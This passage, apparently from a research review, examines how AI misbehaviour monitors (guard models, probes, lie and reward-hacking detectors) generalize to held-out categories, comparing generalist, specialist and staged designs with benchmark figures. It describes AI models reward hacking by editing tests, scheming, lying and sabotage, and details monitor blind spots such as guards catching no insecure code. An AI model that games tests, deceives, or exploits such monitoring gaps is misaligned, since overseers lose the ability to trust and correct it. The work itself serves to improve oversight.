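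Training the head first and then fine-tuning the whole model reduces this distortion, because the head is already close to correct and the features hardly need to change. In the image tests, this order gave 10% higher accuracy than fine-tuning alone on unfamiliar images and 1% higher accuracy on familiar ones. The distortion does harm only when the pretrained features are good and the new data is very different. Both conditions probably hold when a capable language model is faced with a new kind of misbehaviour.

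The theory applies only partly to monitors. A monitor that answers 1 or 0 uses the language model's existing output layer, so it doesn't start with an untrained head. MOOD's guard models have an added classifier head, so they are closer to the case Kumar and colleagues analysed. All the monitor studies compared here except MOOD used LoRA, while the image experiments updated every weight. Kumar and colleagues compared fine-tuning with a linear probe trained on the same labels, so their result doesn't show negative transfer in the sense of doing worse than the untrained model.

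Two findings suggest that distortion isn't the main cause. Martin and Roger found that Qwen3-8B scored 0.595 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, before training on 42,000 cyber examples and 0.596 after, so there was no sign of broad damage. Beigi and colleagues froze their reward model, so training the classifier couldn't change the model's features, yet the classifier still transferred poorly to and from code gaming.

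Distortion is still a plausible cause of the clearest loss in AutoMonitor-Bench, where the 8B insecure-code monitor made more errors of both kinds on sycophantic answers. Researchers could test this by training a simple classifier to separate sycophantic answers from honest ones using the model's activations, before and after fine-tuning. If the classifier did worse after fine-tuning, the model would have lost some of the relevant information.

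### Labels that teach the wrong thing

Hopkins and colleagues suspect that some of their labels were impossible to learn, because a detector built from the model that followed a star can't report a cause that the model can't access. Even the detectors trained on these cases missed some of them.

Other labels may have been wrong. A model playing a company spokesperson may hold different beliefs while in the role, so its false statement could contradict its usual beliefs without being a lie. A detector trained on such examples would learn to recognise a change of context. This might explain why training on factual lies didn't help with role-play, even though both sets of examples came from the same benchmark.

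*hacktrace* (2026) shows more directly how much the choice of label matters. The researchers trained monitors to detect reward hacking in coding problems where the model can edit the tests. One set of labels recorded whether a shortcut succeeded, so failed attempts counted as negative examples. Monitors trained on these labels detected successful exploits with an AUROC of 0.882 to 0.987, but their AUROC on shortcut attempts was 0.133 to 0.650. An AUROC of 0.133 means that the monitor ranked an attempt below honest work about 87% of the time. Training on labels for the behaviour itself raised the AUROC on attempts to between 0.962 and 0.998.

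Those monitors could detect the behaviour all along, but the success labels had taught them to treat some of it as benign. This is close to redefinition, although the cause was the labels rather than a vague prompt. Where the model couldn't edit the tests, the gap was much smaller, at 0.05 to 0.15 on failed attempts. Label problems are also unlikely to explain the insecure-code monitors, because a security hole is visible in the program and its labels are fairly clear.

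### One line from safe to unsafe

Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of their Qwen2.5-32B guard model to see how it represents unfamiliar failures. They took 200 conversations from each test set and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. The familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies fell along the same line, while tool deception and insecure code fell far from it.

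A single line is a natural result of training on one yes-or-no label. The guard's head computes a weighted sum of the activations, so only a conversation's position in one direction affects its score. Training doesn't reward the model for preserving other differences between familiar conversations. An insecure program can be far from everything in the training data and still get a low suspicion score. This guard caught none of the insecure programs.

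Feng and colleagues report that a novelty detector, Mahalanobis distance, raised recall most for the sets far from the line in the plot. This is true in relative terms, because recall on those three sets started at or near zero. In percentage points, however, none of them gained more than about three, while jailbreaks gained 22 and scheming 19.

Shortcuts and redefinition would both produce such a plot, because each leaves the guard with a single narrow concept of what is unsafe. The plot is little help in judging distortion because there is no matching plot of the model before its safety training. It also omits most of the detail in the activations, so the guard may still represent distinctions that its head does not use.

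### Adding more kinds of training data

If monitors rely on shortcuts, more varied training data should help, because a surface feature that identifies one category of misbehaviour will usually fail for another. Training on more categories should also make monitors less likely to learn a narrow definition of misbehaviour.

Gemma-3-27B lie detectors trained on one type of lie generalised poorly to the others, and training on half of the types together did no better, perhaps partly because of the noisy labels. Most of the improvement came in the first 50 updates, or about 400 examples.

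Cooney and colleagues also took a deception probe originally trained on true and false facts and tried training it on data that covered a wider range of reasons for lying. Across 31 models, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. The probe improved on some models, but on Qwen 3.5 27B its accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.82.

More categories usually bring more examples, so either could explain an improvement. *Telling FIBS* (2026) separates the two for probes that detect sabotage. The researchers kept the number of training examples fixed and drew them from between 1 and 28 families of honest and deceptive behaviour, repeating each setting with ten random orderings of the families. They tested the probes on 14 sabotage scenarios. Only 16 of 108 comparisons showed a clear gain from using more families. If the comparisons used 95% intervals and variety had no effect, about three would have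 shown a gain by chance, so the effect is probably real but small. Some of the gain could also arise because a probe trained on more families is more likely to have seen one that resembles the test.

### Six monitors against one

Feng and colleagues designed an experiment to remove the effect of that resemblance. They trained seven guard models, each on MOOD's ordinary training data plus one of the seven failure sets. To test a given failure, they ran the six guards that hadn't trained on it and counted a conversation as caught if any of them flagged it, a method they call the union. They then trained a single guard on all six of the other failures together, which they call all-but-one.

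Similarity between two sets helps both the union and the all-but-one guard. Suppose that adding hidden tool use helps a guard detect missing tools because the conversations look alike. The union gets this benefit from one of its six members, and the all-but-one guard gets it from the same data. If the all-but-one guard catches more than the union's six members combined, it must have learned something from the mixture that it could not have learned from any single addition.

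The table gives recall for Gemma 2 9B. The last column shows how many of the six base models did better with the all-but-one guard than with the union.

| Held-out failure | No added data | Union of six guards | All-but-one guard | Models that favour all-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% | 2 of 6 |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% | 4 of 6 |
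| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 4 of 6 |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% | 6 of 6 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% | 2 of 6 |
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% | 0 of 6 |

Variety helped most with scheming, where the all-but-one guard did better on every base model, by 5 to 34 percentage points. A scheming assistant writes out its harmful plan, so a guard that counts more kinds of behaviour as misbehaviour has plenty of evidence to find. This result favours redefinition. On hidden tool use, the gain was 15 to 17 points on all three Gemma models but no more than about one point on any Qwen model. On insecure code, the counts favour variety, but recall never rose above about 10%. Perhaps a guard doesn't learn to look for flaws in code from training on the other failures.

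Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied data alone, which seems right, but their comparison understates the benefit of variety. Each of the six guards in the union has a 1% false alarm rate, so together they could flag up to 6% of familiar safe conversations. The all-but-one guard flags only 1%, so a tie in recall favours it.

The extra data also helped more than the conclusion suggests. Adding data on the other six failures raised the 9B guard's average recall on a held-out failure from 31% to 52%, while adding both novelty detectors to the original guard raised it only to 39%. Some of the gain from the extra data came from similarities between the test sets, but a developer's next failure may also resemble an earlier one.

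Two other differences could have inflated the all-but-one results. That guard had between 8,032 and 9,652 added conversations, while each guard in the union had at most 2,203, so the amount of data changed along with its variety. The added conversations were also all unsafe, and most were unusual, so the guard could have learned to treat anything unusual as unsafe. It might then flag harmless Swahili conversations too, which the published comparison would not show because it measures only recall on unsafe ones.

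Adding more varied data sometimes lowered recall. The Gemma 2 2B guard caught 72.0% of controlling replies with no added data and 68.6% with the six other failures added. The 27B guard's recall fell from 84.7% to 81.5%. These drops are small and could be due to chance, but a general tendency to flag less can't explain them, because the false alarm rate on familiar conversations was held fixed.

### Larger monitors

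Larger guard models caught more of the held-out failures. The table shows recall for MOOD's guards with no novelty detector and no added failures. Its second column averages all seven failures.

| Base model | All seven failures | Jailbreaks | Scheming | Hidden tool use | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.4% | 27.4% | 14.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.3% | 46.3% | 37.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
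| Gemma 2 27B | 32.9% | 49.5% | 42.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.5% | 12.4% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.0% | 26.5% | 19.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 28.5% | 32.0% | 24.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Nearly all the improvement was on failures that the smaller guards already caught some of the time. A guard more than 20 times larger still caught no insecure code. The larger models surely contain more knowledge about security holes, so a lack of knowledge is an unlikely cause of the misses. The result is consistent with a guard that has learned a narrow concept of what is unsafe, whether through shortcuts or redefinition, and doesn't apply the rest of its knowledge.

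The Gemma guards barely improved beyond 9B. Feng and colleagues think the 27B model may have been poorly trained, because they used the same settings at every size. Larger guards didn't reliably make better use of varied data. With the other six failures added to the training data, recall on scheming fell from 81.8% for the smallest Qwen model to 69.2% for the largest. Recall on hidden tool use rose from 22.7% to 45.0% across the Gemma models.

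In AutoMonitor-Bench, doubling the monitor's size hardly changed how well it detected gaming in code. After training on insecure code, J (one minus the sum of the two error rates) was 0.08 for the 4B monitor and 0.09 for the 8B one. After training on all five subsets, J was 0.23 for the 4B monitor and 0.21 for the 8B one. Before training, the 8B model was much better than the 4B one at detecting insecure code, but this advantage didn't carry over to detecting gaming.

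Increasing the model's size improved the monitor trained on sycophantic answers, but mostly on material similar to its training data. From 4B to 8B parameters, its false alarm rate fell from 66% to 18% in its own category and from 64% to 21% on gaming in questions, but only from 89% to 79% on honest programs. Answer bias would produce this pattern if the larger monitor had learned to recognise evidence in prose answers but still relied on the base rate when it read code.

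Larger models can also learn many shortcuts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, 22 of the 50 most important features were shortcuts on Gemma-3-27B, compared with 14 on Llama-3.1-8B. The models come from different families, so size may not explain the difference.

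## One general monitor or several specialised ones

A developer who wants to catch many kinds of misbehaviour could prompt a single model with descriptions of all of them, or fine-tune a single model on every category they have examples of. They could also train a separate specialist for each category and act when any of them flags a transcript. Or they could first run a weaker monitor that uses less compute, and have a stronger one read only the transcripts it flags. A category missing from the training data affects each design differently. False alarms matter for all of them, because misbehaviour is usually rare.

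### False alarms at a realistic base rate

Suppose a company's coding agents produce a million transcripts, 1,000 of which game their tests. None of the 8B monitors that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned had seen specification gaming in training. If their published error rates on gaming in code applied here, the monitors would do as follows:

| 8B monitor | Gaming cases caught | Honest transcripts flagged | Alarms per real case |
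|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 567 | 466,000 | 822 |
| Trained on insecure code | 101 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Trained on harmful answers | 557 | 191,000 | 344 |
| Trained on sycophantic answers | 848 | 789,000 | 932 |
| Trained on all five subsets | 221 | 7,000 | 33 |

If a share π of the transcripts is misbehaviour, and the monitor has recall H and false alarm rate F, the number of alarms per real case is

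1 + (1 − π)F / (πH)

When π is 0.001, this is 1 + 999F/H. Someone who picked transcripts at random would read 1,000 for each real case. The monitor trained on sycophantic answers catches the most gaming, but its alarms are hardly better than a random sample. At one minute per transcript, reviewing its alarms would take about 13,000 hours. Reviewing the alarms from the monitor trained on all five subsets would take 120 hours, but that monitor misses 779 of the 1,000 cases.

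The monitor trained on harmful answers finds 336 more cases than the one trained on all five subsets, but it also raises about 184,000 more alarms, or roughly 550 for each extra case. The extra alarms could be worthwhile if the cases were sabotage, but probably not if they were hard-coded test results in a prototype.

These counts are rough. The benchmark's honest programs were written for requests that include deliberate temptations to misbehave, so false alarms may be rarer on ordinary code. The lowest false alarm rates are also based on very few errors. The monitor trained on all five subsets flagged about one of 149 honest programs, but its true false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 3.7%, which would mean 37,000 false alarms instead of 7,000. For half of its alarms to be real, its false alarm rate would have to be about 0.02%.

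### One model for every category

Prompted monitors avoid the problem of categories missing from the fine-tuning data, but they can still be bad at detecting those categories. Across the benchmark's gaming tasks in both code and question answering, GPT-4o-mini missed 18% of the gaming and flagged 50% of the honest responses. Gemini-2.5-Flash missed 21% and flagged 55%. The 8B monitor trained on all five subsets, which did not include gaming, missed about 54% but flagged fewer than 1% of the honest responses. Its two error rates therefore added up to less than either prompted model's.

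This comparison uses one threshold per model, and both prompted models are small by current standards. The better prompted models that Quan and colleagues tested did well on reward hacking, so a strong general-purpose model may well beat the 8B monitor on gaming too.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compares 33 systems from 17 developers. Some are prompted general-purpose models, and others are specialised systems such as guard models. Most of the guard models cover many kinds of harm, so they are closer to a single monitor trained on many categories than to several specialised monitors. One test set contains 1,000 pairs of requests and harmful responses, spread over ten categories, and 300 harmless pairs. The table shows the five systems with the highest detection rates on this test set.

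| System | Type | Harmful responses detected | False alarms | Seconds per response | Cost per million responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | Generalist | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 | $14 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | Guard | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 | $86 |
| GPT-5.2 | Generalist | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 | $950 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Generalist | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.76 | $107 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | Guard | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 | $243 |

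The differences in detection between the guards and the generalists are not statistically significant. The guards are faster, and a busy service could run them for much less than the costs in the table. When Waibl and colleagues processed many responses at once on a cheaper graphics chip, the cost per million responses fell to about $11 for Qwen3Guard and $3 for PolyGuard-Qwen. These prices are for short exchanges, so long agent transcripts would cost far more.

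The false alarm column is less informative than it looks. Waibl and colleagues point out that zero false alarms on 300 harmless cases is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.3%. At that rate, a monitor would raise 13,000 false alarms on a million harmless transcripts.

Both kinds of system were weak in some categories. The researchers counted a blind spot wherever a system's detection rate in one category was at least 20 percentage points below its overall rate. They found 30, 23 of them in specialised systems. Llama Guard 4 caught 82% of harmful responses overall but only 43% of those involving academic dishonesty, spam and similar offences. GPT-5.2 caught 90% of harmful requests overall but 67% of those about self-harm.

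When a prompted monitor has such a gap, adding the missing category to its prompt doesn't always help. GPT-5.2 classified 93.9% of requests correctly with a short prompt that only asked for a verdict, but 89.8% with a longer prompt that described all 11 categories of harmful request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 74.5% to 84.5% with the longer prompt, but it did just as well with a version of that prompt that left out the categories.

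BELLS-O can't show how a guard handles a kind of harm absent from its training, because the benchmark covers familiar categories, such as hate speech and cyberattacks, and the guards' developers probably trained on most of them. BELLS-O also contains no agent transcripts. For a new category, the best evidence on a broadly trained monitor is still the 8B result on gaming, where training improved discrimination but left the monitor flagging too rarely. Resetting the threshold could recover some of the missed cases, and instruction training might help the monitor follow a description of the new category.

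### A bank of specialists

With a bank of specialists, developers can add a category without retraining the others. But every specialist brings its own false alarms. If specialist i has a false alarm rate of fᵢ and the specialists' errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them flags a benign transcript is

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ)

Each factor (1 − fᵢ) is the chance that one specialist doesn't flag a benign transcript, and the product is the chance that none of them do. Ten specialists with false positive rates of 1% would together flag 9.6% of benign transcripts. To keep the total at 1%, each would need a rate of about 0.1%, and the higher thresholds would make each one miss more misbehaviour. Specialists built from the same base model will probably make some of the same mistakes, so the true total may be lower than the formula gives. It is always at least the highest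 single rate and at most the sum of the rates.

The rates in this formula must be measured on all the traffic the specialists read. The next table uses published false alarm rates for three 8B specialists. The middle column gives each one's rate in the category it was trained on, and the last column its rate on honest programs in the gaming set.

| Specialist | Own category | Honest programs in the gaming set |
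|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers | 13.8% | 19.1% |
| Sycophantic answers | 18.1% | 79.0% |
| Any of the three, if independent | 31.4% | 83.2% |

A developer who measured each specialist only on its own category would expect the bank of specialists to flag 31% of benign transcripts, but it would flag 83% of honest programs. That figure would be at least 79% however much the errors overlapped. The bank would catch 94% of the gaming if the misses were independent, but largely because it flags most programs, honest or not. Its recall minus its false alarm rate would be 0.11, about the same as the untrained model's.

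BELLS-O reports a similar result for PIGuard, a detector trained to recognise prompt injections. PIGuard caught 92% of injections and flagged only 0.3% of the harmless prompts in the same test sets. No generalist caught more than 69%, although the researchers had asked the generalists about harm, not injections. But PIGuard also flagged 58.5% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it would work very poorly for a service that often receives such requests, though well for one that never does.

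Routing can prevent many of these false alarms. If the sycophancy specialist reads only prose answers, its 79% false alarm rate on code no longer matters. But routing can also cause the bank to miss new kinds of misbehaviour. If only the insecure-code specialist reads programs, the bank catches 10% of the gaming in code, because it has no gaming specialist and the other specialists don't receive those transcripts.

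Combining detectors may not help even without routing. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) tested this in *Escalate or Close* on attacks against websites, a different problem with a similar structure. They trained detectors on six of seven families of attack and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for each family. They also combined models into three pairs, in which either model could send a request for closer examination, but the pair sent no more harmless requests than a single model did. No pair caught significantly more attacks than its better member alone on any of the seven held-out families.

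### A cheap monitor in front of a strong one

A staged design can save a lot of money. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, calculate the cost of reading a harmless input as

C = C₁ + f · C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of harmless inputs that the first stage passes on. If the first stage costs 4% as much as the second and passes on 5% of inputs, the whole system costs 9% as much as running the second stage on everything. The researchers trained classifiers to detect requests for help with biological weapons. The best first stages reused computations from the model they were protecting, and they cut the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance.

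Some two-stage systems did slightly better than the strong classifier alone. The researchers think this is because the two classifiers made different mistakes. The one that used less compute filtered out many harmless requests that the strong one would have flagged, but few harmful ones.

A held-out category can undo this advantage, because the second stage can't catch cases that the first stage misses. Suppose the 8B monitors served as first stages for the million coding transcripts. The monitor trained on all five subsets would flag about 7,200 transcripts, but only 221 of them would be gaming cases, so even a perfect second stage could find no more than that. The monitor trained on harmful answers would flag about 191,000 transcripts, including 557 gaming cases, and the untrained model would flag 466,000, including 567. Many more false alarms are therefore acceptable in a first stage than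 in a monitor whose alarms go straight to people, and here the monitor trained on harmful answers looks like the best choice.

Kisielewicz and colleagues measured this effect on website attacks. The first stage passed the 20% of requests it scored as most suspicious to Jev, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability and was not trained on their attack data. In every case, the complete system could send 5% of harmless requests for examination. The held-out family was path traversal, where an attacker tries to reach files outside a website's public folder.

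| First stage | Held-out path traversal caught |
|---|---|
| None (Jev reads everything) | 99% |
| Fixed rules, with no training on attacks | 97% |
| ModernBERT, a small language model trained on the other families | 79% |
| Simple character-pattern model trained on the other families | 19% |

The fixed rules did best as a first stage here, but they were less reliable on 423 recent exploits. The system caught 73% of these when the rules ran first, while Jev alone caught 98%. Jev's results may somewhat overstate its ability, because its undisclosed training data could include these well-known attack families.

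Some staged systems pass on only the cases with uncertain scores from the first stage. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a design in which a probe decides the clear cases and a prompted language model reads those that score between two thresholds. Widening the gap between the thresholds raises the cost. The design works only if the first stage gives unfamiliar misbehaviour an uncertain score, which it may not. Across ten training runs, ModernBERT assigned a less than 5% probability of being an attack to between 37% and 60% of the held-out path traversal.

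The best-documented staged system in production conditions is Anthropic's defence against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first built a version in which a small model reads every exchange and passes about 10% of the traffic to a model three times its size. This version used 5.4 times less compute than Anthropic's earlier single classifier, although a factor of three of that reduction came from a more efficient second-stage model. The small model accounted for about 77% of the compute this version used, because it reads everything.

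They then replaced the first stage with a probe, which adds almost no compute, and added a probe to the second stage. The resulting system used less than a fortieth of the single classifier's compute. In a test on production traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, whereas an older version had refused 0.38%. A staged system can therefore keep alarms rare enough for everyday use. But these classifiers detect one well-defined kind of harm, and the low flag rate doesn't show how well they would work on another.

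Developers can check whether the first stage is missing a kind of misbehaviour by also sending the second stage a small random sample of the transcripts that the first stage doesn't flag. In the coding example, a 1% sample of the transcripts not flagged by the monitor trained on all five subsets would contain about 9,900 transcripts, including eight gaming cases on average. If the second stage recognised most of those cases, the developer would know that the first stage was probably missing hundreds. A novelty detector could select further transcripts for the second stage, but it might also send many harmless ones.

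### A test for claims of generality

High scores on many familiar categories don't show that a monitor is general. A better test leaves out each category in turn. For category k, the developer trains a monitor M₋ₖ on all the other categories and compares it with M₀, the untrained model:

transferₖ = AUROCₖ(M₋ₖ) − AUROCₖ(M₀)

Both AUROCs are computed on test transcripts of category k. A negative value means negative transfer. Developers should report the value for each category, since an average could hide a serious loss in one of them.

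It also helps to train a monitor on every category, including k, and test it on the same transcripts. This shows how much of a poor result comes from leaving k out and how much from the transcripts being difficult. When Kisielewicz and colleagues did this, ModernBERT caught 99.8% of path traversal attacks after training on that family and 55.4% of the same attacks when the family was held out.

Developers should also report the miss rate and the false alarm rate, at a threshold chosen without any examples of the held-out category.

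The benign test cases should come from every kind of traffic that the monitor will read, and some should closely resemble the misbehaviour. When Kisielewicz and colleagues trained ModernBERT on older exploits as well as the attack families, it caught 99% of the recent exploits. But it also flagged 89% of 62 harmless requests, which they had made by taking exploit requests and replacing the attack in each with a harmless value, such as an ordinary search term. ModernBERT had largely learned what requests from a security scanner look like, and a test that measured only recall would have counted this as success. The matched pairs in AutoMonitor-Bench guard against the same mistake.

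A single average can also hide a high false-positive rate on one source of harmless traffic. Twenty-one websites had enough harmless requests to compare. Jev flagged none of these requests at 11 of the websites but 88% of them at another, where a program kept sending a stray pair of brackets.

The number of benign transcripts a developer tests limits how low a false alarm rate they can claim. Using Waibl and colleagues' method, a developer would need about 3,800 benign transcripts with no false alarms to show that the rate is below 0.1%. They would need about 19,000 such transcripts to show that it is below 0.02%, the rate at which half of the broadly trained monitor's alarms would be real.

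Repeated training runs matter most for the held-out category. Across ten runs, ModernBERT caught between 50% and 81% of the held-out path traversal attacks, although every run caught at least 98.4% of attacks from familiar families. A developer who looked only at familiar attacks would have seen no reason to prefer one run over another. With six categories and five seeds, the full test needs 30 training runs, plus five for the monitor trained on all six categories. That is practical for small models, since Yang and colleagues trained their 4B monitors on a single GPU.

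None of the main monitor studies meets all these requirements. Feng and colleagues lacked a clean untrained baseline, and Quan and colleagues held out sources rather than categories. Yang and colleagues trained each monitor once, reported no AUROC, and held out only specification gaming from their broadest training set.
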